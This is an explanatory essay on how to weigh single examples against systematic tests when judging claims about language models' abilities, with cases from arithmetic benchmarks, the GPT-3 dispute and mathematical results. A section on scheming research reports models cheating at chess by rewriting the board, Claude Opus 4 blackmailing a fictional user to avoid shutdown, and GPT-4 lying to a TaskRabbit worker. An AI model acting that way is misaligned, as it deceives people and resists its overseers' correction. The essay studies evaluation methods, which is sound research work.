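# Evidence for claims about what language models can do: single examples, systematic tests and the timing of publication

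## What a capability claim says

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, cannot, or can to some degree perform a kind of task. Such claims became common with large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. These models can do many tasks that nobody built them for, so people have to try each one to find out what it can do. Companies, researchers and ordinary users report what they find, and buyers and regulators act on the reports.

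Capability claims usually take a short form, which Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, reduce to "M is able to φ", where M is a model and φ a task. An example is "GPT-5 can multiply large numbers", which is about a model OpenAI released in 2025. To check this claim, one would need to know whether "GPT-5" means the trained network alone or the chat product around it, which may have a calculator, and whether "large" means three digits or fifteen. One would also need to know whether the model may write out its working or try again after a mistake, and whether it has to be right every time or only more often than a person working by hand.

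The answers can decide whether the sentence is true. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight models 500 multiplication problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the true product to 15 significant digits. Where a model allowed it, they ran the test at a high and a low reasoning setting. That setting governs how much working the model writes before it answers, which they measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Four of the models came out like this:

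| Model | Correct, most reasoning | Correct, least reasoning | Average tokens per problem, most / least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 14.2% | 8,749 / 21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% | 18.2% | 5,789 / 22 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63.6% | 20.2% | 6,921 / 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 20.6% | 11,901 / 101 |

Newer models have since replaced all four, but the point here is the size of the gap. The claim "GPT-5 can multiply large numbers" doesn't include a setting, yet it is close to true in one column and mostly false in the next.

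### Kinds of claim

Suppose a user has saved ten transcripts, each showing a model multiplying two eight-digit numbers, and the model got seven of the answers right. How well the transcripts support a claim about the model depends on what the user claims.

The most modest capability claim is an existence claim: the system did this at least once, under stated conditions. Any one of the seven examples is enough to support it, provided the record is genuine and the model got the answer by multiplying. The second condition is easy to overlook. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct reply is no evidence that it can add.

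A rate claim is about how often a system succeeds on a defined set of tasks. "Seven out of ten" is a rate only if the user chose the ten problems beforehand and kept every transcript. If the user tried forty and saved the ten most interesting, nobody can recover the rate from those ten. Anecdotal tests usually have this problem. They consist of one or a few informally chosen trials, with no record of how they were chosen or of the other trials.

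Even with complete records, "how often" can mean more than one thing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single try. Given five tries at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once, and only 15.5% all five times. Each figure is a fair answer to how many of these tasks the agent can do. The 52.9% figure matters to a user who can check the output and rerun the agent, but not to one who has to rely on the first answer.

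A comparison claim is a claim that a system outperforms another model or people. Ten transcripts from one model are at best half the evidence for it. The other half has to come from testing the other model, or people, on the same problems under carefully chosen conditions. In the multiplication test, GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 55 percentage points with both at their highest reasoning setting, and lost to it by about six with both at their lowest. The claim "GPT-5 is better at multiplication than Gemini" therefore needs to specify the reasoning setting. A comparison with people needs to specify which people were tested, how much time they had, and whether they could use paper.

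Claims of general ability, such as "it can do arithmetic" or "it can reason", go further still, because they are inferences from particular results to something that lies behind them. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance, how well a system does on a given test, from capability, the underlying property that accounts for its performance and should predict how it does elsewhere. He asks whether a chess program that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur is "good at chess". The arithmetic results raise a similar difficulty, since GPT-5 at its highest setting got 98.4% of additions exactly right, and about the same share of multiplications, but only 46.8% of exponentiations and 34.4% of standard deviations. Whether that amounts to being able to do arithmetic depends on which kinds of arithmetic the speaker had in mind, and seven correct products of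 eight-digit numbers cover only a small part of it.

A test can also measure several abilities at once. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs (2026)* gives the example of a widely used set of school word problems. A wrong answer there may come from misreading the question, a bad plan or a slip in the calculation, and the score does not separate them. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement (2026)* defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar problems, which is one way to make general claims easier to handle. Under that definition, a single result, good or bad, does not establish whether a model has a capability.

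The remaining kind of capability claim is that models cannot do something, and researchers often state such claims more broadly than their tests allow. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) holds that mathematics has exposed "fundamental limits" in the reasoning of language models, particularly in arithmetic. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) starts from the statement that large language models "frequently fail at multi-digit arithmetic", then tests several small base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Results on its 16,991 problems may well show how those small models go wrong, but they do not support a claim about language models in general, and such a claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 97.8%.

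The three wrong transcripts in the user's folder need the same caution. A model may fail because the wording was ambiguous, because it happened to generate a wrong digit early on, or because the marking program misread a correct answer. Someone who says "it cannot multiply eight-digit numbers" should therefore specify the model version, the problems, the help given and the number of attempts, just as someone who says it can should. Inability is harder to establish, because one genuine success shows that a model can sometimes do a task, while no number of failures shows that it can't under any conditions. "It got none of these 50 right in 32 attempts each, without tools" is still a respectable finding to publish.

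### Why the same model gives different answers

The network at the core of a language model takes in a list of tokens and computes a score for every token that might come next. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats to build an answer. Because of sampling, the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

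A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The output can vary even at temperature zero, where the procedure always takes the highest-scoring token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models (2026)* reports that exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for one OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, and about 9% for a small Llama model. Bjarnason and colleagues trace this sort of variation to the systems that run the models, such as rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests.

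Because a model's answers vary between attempts, it may solve a problem on a retry that it failed the first time. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic problems in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, and allowed 32 attempts at each of 50 problems. On three-digit addition, the smallest model solved 4 of the 50 problems at the first attempt and 49 within 32 attempts. On multiplication with seven digits or more, the same model solved none within 32 attempts. A low score on first attempts therefore doesn't show whether a model would solve many more problems or none with further attempts. Liu and colleagues note that problems left unsolved after 32 attempts are not necessarily impossible for the model.

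The prompt and software used to test a model matter as much as the draw. A tester first has to turn the problem into a prompt, the text that the model receives, usually by putting it into a template such as "What is x + y?". Different templates for the same problem can give different results. The tester also needs a harness (some writers call it a scaffold), the software that prompts the model, gives it tools such as a calculator or a web browser, and collects its answers. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding model called Devstral-2 in two harnesses on the same 500 tasks. It averaged 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other.

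The configuration consists of the exact model version, prompt, reasoning setting, tools, sampling settings and budget. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides roughly the same information into two parts. Identity conditions, such as the model's name and version, identify what is being tested, and the operational context covers the circumstances of the test.

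Where to draw the line between a model and the system around it is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin count only the network as the model and treat everything around it as background conditions, though they allow that a sufficiently elaborate harness makes a new system. A buyer is more likely to mean the whole product. Either usage works if the speaker specifies it, but outsiders sometimes cannot know which one they are testing. Kreitner and colleagues told every model not to use a calculator, but could not check whether the companies' own systems used one anyway. They therefore treat those systems' scores, including GPT-5's 97.8%, as upper bounds.

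Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and retries to bring out the best a model can do. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that tests without elicitation can badly misjudge a model (*Best Practice*, 2026). A prompt that suits a model poorly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. But heavy elicitation shows what a model can do when experts use it, and an ordinary user asking an ordinary question may get much less. The guidance also warns that testers can tune their prompts so closely to one set of problems that the score no longer holds for others.

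### Benchmarks and contamination

Most rate and comparison claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The 500 multiplication problems and the rule that an answer must match to 15 significant digits are a small benchmark. Benchmarks save testers from having to invent problems, and they let different people test different models with the same tasks and scoring rule.

A benchmark's fixed list is also a weakness, because what the benchmark measures can differ from what people want to know. A high score on multiplying random fifteen-digit numbers may not reliably predict how well a model handles a company's invoices. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

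Contamination is a further problem, which hardly arises with older kinds of software. Models learn from text gathered largely from the internet, where many benchmarks can also be found. If a test's questions or answers were in the training data, the model may be recalling them. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a man who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, but who has seen every vase in the test before, with its label, and gets a perfect score by remembering them.

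The sum 23 + 34 has surely appeared in print many times, so a model may answer it correctly from memory, without adding. Two random fifteen-digit numbers have almost certainly never appeared together in print, so a model that multiplies them correctly must have worked out the product or used a tool. New problems are harder to produce in most other subjects, but testers can keep their questions or answers private, as the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests.

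### Where claims appear

A capability claim may first appear in a social media post with a screenshot, or in a company announcement on the day a model comes out. The company often publishes a technical report as well, a longer document with tables of scores and some account of how it got them. Harding and Sharadin use the example of OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, which the company itself published in 2023. Leaderboards, which are public rankings of models on a benchmark, are a continuous source of claims about how models compare.

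Researchers mostly write papers, which they commonly release first as preprints, made public before or without review by a journal or conference. Some preprints later pass review. The multiplication study, for example, was a preprint in October 2025 and appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The same figure can appear in a paper's table, then in a company's chart, then in a one-line post, and readers of the post may see no configuration at all.

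Testers have no settled rules. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026. Two questions remain open. The first is how to make a test systematic, so that its tasks, conditions, number of trials and scoring are recorded, its result estimates something, and other people can repeat it. The second is whether someone with a striking result should wait for such a test before publishing, since delay and haste both have drawbacks.

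## What single examples can show

One success is stronger evidence about what a model can do than one failure. If a model correctly multiplies two eight-digit numbers under known conditions, it can do so at least once, even if it fails later. A wrong answer shows only that one configuration failed on one attempt.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, experimented in 2020 with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. In his account, *GPT 3*, he argues that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He compares testing a model to giving a child an IQ test. Hardly anyone does very well by accident, but a bored or frightened child can easily do badly, so a low score may have more to do with the testing than with the child. He also knew of cases where a new prompt had changed the result. In one, better prompts raised GPT-3's score from below chance to above 70% on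 a benchmark that asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that success on a test for dangerous abilities sets a lower bound on what a system can do, though it may not do as well in other contexts. They argue that failure cannot set an upper bound, because testers cannot tell whether they have found the best way of using the model. For example, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a benchmark's set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In a new harness built by another team, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

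Repeating a failed test doesn't necessarily show whether a model can produce the right answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to a wrong answer and 35% to the right one. At temperature zero it picks the more likely answer, so a tester who asked a hundred times would get the same mistake almost every time. With random sampling, the right answer would come up about one time in three. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum post from GPT-3's early days, says that some of the failures people were sharing had arisen in much this way.

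A single success shows that a model can do something, even if it fails on other attempts. The reverse holds for claims of reliability. One wrong answer refutes the claim that a model always multiplies eight-digit numbers correctly, and no run of right answers can prove it. Similarly, if a company says its chatbot never gives out customers' addresses, a single transcript in which it does refutes the claim.

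Under Gwern's rule, failures can still count against a claim that a model has an ability. Gwern wants critics to try several prompts and settings, and to look at how the answers go wrong, before considering that the model may be unable to do the task. Each serious and different attempt that fails makes hidden ability less likely. People misapply the rule if they blame every failure on the prompt, because then nothing could count against a claim of ability.

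### Successes that prove less than they seem to

How much a success proves depends on how easily a system without the ability could have produced it. A model that guesses gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so one correct answer is weak evidence. A correct product of two eight-digit numbers is much stronger evidence. It has 15 or 16 digits, so even a model that already had the first three and the last would need to guess at least eleven more, with at most a one in a hundred billion chance of getting them all right.

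In arithmetic, luck is easy to rule out, and so is memorization if the numbers are random. Memorization is a bigger problem with questions in words. In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, published on BLOG@CACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, warn against using famous puzzles because they appear many times in a model's training data. These include the standard tests of whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. A new question can also end up in training data once someone publishes it. An easy precaution is to change the names and details and ask again.

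A person may also have done part of the work. In the best-known case, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and had pretended to be blind. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that retellings often omit a researcher's role. The researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because GPT-4 could not browse the web. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell what hints the model received. GPT-4 may well have made up the lie itself, but the story is poor evidence for what many people took it to show, that the model could plan and carry out such a scheme alone.

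### The dispute over GPT-3

Between 2020 and 2022, Marcus and Davis argued with the blogger Scott Alexander about what GPT-3's mistakes meant. The models are long out of date, but both sides published enough detail for others to see where the evidence was weak.

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of the world, and gave six of its failures as examples. In one, a person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, drinks it and dies. In another, the host of a dinner party has a table too wide for the doorway, so the host saws the door in half.

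OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so an acquaintance with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Their article linked to a list of all 157, which they graded in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every question that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of those questions. GPT-3 would probably have done better on the full set. As Gwern noted, AI Dungeon was also a poor substitute for GPT-3, because its makers had adapted the model to produce entertaining stories.

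The 157 tests also came from only about 83 prompts, some of them nearly identical, because Summers-Stay ran all but nine of the prompts at two settings, temperature zero and a more random one. For at least two of the six published failures, the full list contains a success on the same prompt at the other setting. In one, GPT-3's continuation at temperature zero had the door sawed in half, while the more random continuation had the table taken apart, which Marcus and Davis graded as a success. The other failure, from the more random setting, began with a guest stirring lemonade with a cigarette and moved on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature zero, GPT-3 had continued that story acceptably.

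The marking of GPT-3's answers was partly a matter of taste. One prompt describes a diner in a restaurant who has no spoon and tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, the diner has to ask a neighbor to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure, on the grounds that nobody in a restaurant does that.

Still, they published the whole list, with the settings and their reasons for each mark, which few people who posted GPT-3 transcripts did. People who read only the article would have seen six examples, all of them failures.

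In June 2022, Alexander ran those six prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted four good answers, one that deserved half credit and one that deserved none. He also tried nine prompts that GPT-2, an earlier model, had failed when Marcus tried them in January 2020. The newer GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked, and it also handled similar questions that he made up in case OpenAI had trained it on the originals. Alexander concluded that each new model was fixing the failures Marcus had found in the last one, but he added that this did not prove Marcus wrong about whether such models lacked some deeper kind of intelligence.

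Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepting that the models were improving but arguing that the exact wording of old examples mattered less than whether the same kinds of mistake kept appearing. He also complained that OpenAI had never granted him and Davis the access to GPT-3 that they asked for in 2020. He wrote that they could form only "a pretty good hunch" from about 150 tests that someone else had run as a favor.

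The two men then re-ran their whole list on the newer version. BLOG@CACM carries the result, which looks very different from Alexander's:

| Questions | GPT-3 in August 2020 | GPT-3 in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The six published failures | 0 right, 6 wrong | 4 right, 1 borderline, 1 wrong |
| The full list | 45% right, 10% borderline, 45% wrong | 50% right, 10% borderline, 40% wrong |

Marcus and Davis saw fewer wild answers than before, but the share of correct answers had risen by only five percentage points in 22 months. Some answers had got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two left and three more joined, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

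Part of the difference between the rows comes from re-running only the failures. A model with a 50% chance of getting any question right on any attempt will get about 50 out of 100 questions wrong. If the same model, unchanged, is asked those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, so its score on questions it used to fail will rise from zero to 50% without any improvement. If it is retested on six past failures, it will pass three on average, and four or more about 34% of the time, so a result like Alexander's would not be surprising from an unchanged model.

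If a model succeeds on a set of prompts half the time, re-running only its past successes would make its success rate appear to fall from 100% to 50%, even though the model hasn't changed. This effect may explain some users' reports that a model has become worse at their favorite prompts.

The example treats every question as a coin toss, but a model answers some real questions more reliably than others. If a model always passed some questions and always failed the others, re-running the failures would change nothing. GPT-3 seems to have been somewhere between these two cases, judging by the sawn door and the cigarette. Some of Alexander's four good answers were probably luck, but six single attempts can't show how many.

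The full list also favors the newer version, though less strongly, because Marcus and Davis had removed questions that AI Dungeon got right. This left a list weighted towards the 2020 model's weaknesses. With so few prompts, a five-point difference could also be noise.

Alexander's broader forecast has held up well, as current models routinely answer questions like these six. His six re-runs are still no better as evidence than they were in 2022. The full list, which showed a much smaller change, was the better guide to how much GPT-3 had changed.

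Marcus predicted that within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in it. That prediction would have come true for nearly any imperfect model. A system that answers 95% of questions correctly will get most of the previously published failures right, but a determined critic will still find plenty of new ones. Alexander's examples of corrected failures and Marcus's new failures could both have come from that system, or from one that was right half the time. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a well-known claim that models cannot reason, warns against premature conclusions in both directions because either kind can mislead the public and policymakers.

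### Retries, trimming and sharing

Most transcripts reach readers without a list of the attempts they were chosen from. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how good examples displaced typical ones in 2020. GPT-3 worked much like autocomplete, so users would undo a dull continuation and try again, and cut the text off where it stopped making sense. They shared the interesting results and forgot the boring ones. Other people then passed on the best of what they saw.

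Repeated attempts alone can make a rare success look typical. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a user who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one success to show. If 100 people each try once, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is over 99%. A person who posted that success could honestly and correctly say that the model can do the task, but a reader who concluded that it usually does would be badly wrong.

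Trimming an output is harder to notice than picking the best of several, because it leaves no failed attempt behind. One of Marcus and Davis's prompts describes a baker who needs flour from a bag under a sack of potatoes. GPT-3 wrote that the baker had to move the potatoes, and then that someone had stolen the butter. Marcus and Davis counted the whole continuation as a failure, but it would have looked like a success if they had quoted only the part about the potatoes.

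Showing only selected examples also hides progress. Gwern kept rough track of how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing. With the smallest version of GPT-2 it was a few hundred, with the largest 50 to 100, and with GPT-3 about five, once he had a good prompt. A reader who saw only the chosen poem from each model might have noticed little difference, although Gwern estimated that GPT-3 was about 20 times better by this measure.

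Critics also choose which examples to share. A commenter on the forum post complains that critics share bad samples even more eagerly than enthusiasts share good ones, and that a poor prompt can make good answers very rare. The same discussion includes some sensible remedies. One user had started to mark each time he asked for another answer and to include runs in which GPT-3 failed. Another suggestion was that the software save the answers users rejected. Even a short note such as "best of 20" would give readers most of the information they need.

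### Ape language and AI scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compare some current AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird" and seemed to have invented a compound word.

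The chimpanzee Washoe may have combined the signs for "water" and "bird" deliberately. But researchers at the time mostly recorded their animals' most impressive behavior and did not work out how often it would occur by chance. A chimpanzee that makes many signs will sometimes combine two that happen to fit the occasion. To judge whether "water bird" was deliberate, we would need to know how many of Washoe's other combinations made no sense.

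Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast for ape-language research and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Unlike his colleagues, he documented every interaction between the animal and its trainers. When he studied the videos, he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. A simpler explanation fitted the records better than language did, namely that Nim had learned he would get a treat if he kept signing. Terrace published his findings in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed. A single clip of Nim signing correctly would have been genuine but would not have revealed the problem.

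Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on AI scheming, where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argue that much of the best-known evidence consists of chance observations and striking excerpts. Researchers often add proper caveats, but journalists and other researchers repeat the examples without them. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report how often a behavior occurred, and in what circumstances, along with the examples.

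In one study, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat by rewriting the position on the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. A single transcript of each model cheating would have made them look equally prone to it.

A chimpanzee's abilities stay roughly the same while scientists argue about them, but those of AI models can jump within months, so a study that waits for every possible control may appear too late to matter. Summerfield and colleagues therefore accept that it is sometimes right to release rougher findings early, but they think the field had gone too far towards speed.

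Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports several replies from researchers whose work the critique discusses. Much of the argument was about a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models read a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, had explained before the critique appeared that his team wanted a shocking demonstration and had closed off the harmless options one by one. If the model proposed emailing the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying that he was on a plane. Lynch pointed out that the model could still have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the team had said prominently that this was a stress test, and that researchers were not necessarily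 to blame when others misread their results.

This is a convincing defense of an existence claim. The experiment established that Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail without being told to, at least when it had few other ways to avoid a shutdown. It did not establish how often a model would do this in a real office, though many headlines implied that it had. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes the same distinction between a capability, which testers can bring out by deliberate prompting, and a propensity, which is what a model tends to do.

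Others thought the critique was too sweeping. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, felt people were lumping his work in with weaker studies, although Summerfield and colleagues had praised its strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the blackmail study, said the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reader might think. He wished machine learning researchers had more training in experimental design, but expected the field to keep needing quick exploration too. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, was more critical of researchers who try one prompt and announce a discovery. He wanted to know how likely the behavior is and what makes it more likely.

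AI researchers have less excuse than the Gardners did for relying on a single example. Washoe could see her first swan only once, but anyone who has the full prompt and access to the same model version can repeat a striking exchange as often as the budget allows. Researchers who don't count how often the result recurs have therefore usually chosen not to.

### What informal probing is good for

A benchmark contains only the questions its makers thought of, and people who try things out informally often think of others. Marcus and Davis recall in BLOG@CACM that researchers had tested models on arithmetic for years before anyone checked whether the models could count, which they could not do reliably at the time. People also found unexpected abilities through informal tests. In one example that Gwern collected in 2020, a user named Sharif Shameem discovered that GPT-3 could write code for parts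 of a web page, such as five buttons with random colors and numbers, from a plain description. The code often worked or needed only small repairs, and one working page was enough reason for programmers to examine the ability properly.

Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), a group at Microsoft with early access to GPT-4, made a well-known defense of informal testing in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that standard benchmarks were inadequate, partly because they might all have been in GPT-4's training data, which outsiders could not inspect. They made up new tasks instead, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, and proving in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They admitted that this approach was somewhat subjective and informal, but still concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete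 form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

The unicorn that GPT-4 drew in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is decent evidence that the model could draw a recognizable object by writing code. To check that it had not just copied a drawing from memory, the researchers removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, and it put the horn in the right place. The drawing is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because the researchers chose both the tasks and the examples that readers saw. Inventing new questions guards against testing the model on material from its training data, but it doesn't guard against selective reporting. Outsiders couldn't check the results by repeating the tests, since they had no access to that early version of the model.

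Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object to claims about "sparks" of AGI in general. They argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the strong claim. Surprise at an output is not a test, and researchers should first say what they would expect to see if the model were only recombining patterns from its training data. Their experiments examine patterns inside networks rather than GPT-4's answers, so they do not refute anything in the Microsoft paper, but one of them illustrates the point. The group took a language model trained to classify statements by central bankers and found that a simple formula, applied to the model's internal activity, could predict inflation to some extent. This did not show that the model understood the economy, because the formula also predicted higher inflation from invented sentences about growing numbers of birds than from ones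 about shrinking numbers.

That check took only some made-up sentences, and informal testers can do something similar. After seeing a model do something remarkable, they can write down twenty variations before looking at any more answers, include a few that a model merely matching patterns should get wrong, and keep all the results.

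## Single results that others can check

Suppose a user gives a model a 16-digit number and asks for two eight-digit factors whose product is that number. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. If the answer is correct, it remains correct even if the user tried a hundred times and posted only the last attempt. Mathematical proofs have the same advantage, although experts may need months to check a long one. A proof checker such as Lean is much faster if someone has written the proof in its formal language.

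When a company announces that its AI has solved an open problem, however, it usually makes several claims at once, and a correct proof supports only some of them. Five questions need separate answers:

1. Is the result correct?
2. If a computer checked the proof, does the formal statement match the claim?
3. Is the result new?
4. How much did people contribute?
5. How often does the system succeed on problems of this kind?

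### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks each as solved or open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before and had partly solved eleven others.

Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. "Open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and he hadn't known of these. Weil's post soon came down, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologized.

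According to Bloom, the solutions were real, so the claim was wrong only in presenting them as new. The mistake was easy to make because "found solutions" can mean working out answers or looking them up. The Decoder, a technology news site, criticized Sébastien Bubeck for using the same phrase when he knew what GPT-5 had done. Bubeck, the first author of the "Sparks" paper, had by then moved to OpenAI.

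Whether a solution is new affects what people can infer about the model. A model may have remembered or looked up a published solution, but one that produces a correct proof nobody had written before must have done at least some of the mathematics. Because the ten solutions had already been published, they were not evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

The results were good evidence of another ability, searching the literature. GPT-5 had found papers that a specialist had missed, and anyone could confirm this by reading them. The Decoder notes that this kind of search is most useful where papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms. Weil would have been right if he had claimed only that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature, and Bloom himself called that ability "useful and impressive enough".

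It is hard to show that a result is new for the same reason that it is hard to show that a model can't do something. One earlier paper with the same result would refute the claim of novelty, and no search can rule out that such a paper exists. The risk of missing one is greatest when the problem is obscure, because few people have tried to solve it and few would notice a solution.

A result can also be new in one respect and old in another. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The model's proof follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Nobody had put a full proof into Lean before, though Buzzard had been working on one. Anthropic accurately said that its model had "formalized" the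 theorem.

### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They fell into 372 groups, each of which solved or advanced an open problem. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

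Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. But some of the manuscripts depend on others, so they are not 722 independent pieces of evidence. For example, one proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof uses two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

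None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version. OpenAI had warned that some results without one "could have issues". Fortnow (2026) quotes this warning in *OpenAI Math Collection*, a guide to the computer science papers. A Lean version makes an error of this kind very unlikely, but readers still need to check what the Lean file proves.

Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) counts 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" next to the title could easily have assumed that it did.

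A formal statement can also be subtly wrong. Buzzard gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because in Lean 0 is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required a to be less than 0, no natural number would qualify, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of "Fermat's Last Theorem".

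*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people's main contribution was choosing the problems. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so for most of the papers outsiders have only the company's general description. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind every result.

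The group's involvement was not a review either. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the group said its advice was not an endorsement of the results.

### The success rate behind the 372

OpenAI reported that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9% (372 of 4,000). According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% were special cases. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, lowers the rate to about 6%. Either rate is remarkable for problems that professional mathematicians had left unsolved.

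The 372 groups of papers would look the same whether OpenAI had tried 400 problems or 40,000. A mathematician with a similar problem could expect the model to make progress on it if OpenAI had tried 400, but she would probably be wasting her time if it had tried 40,000.

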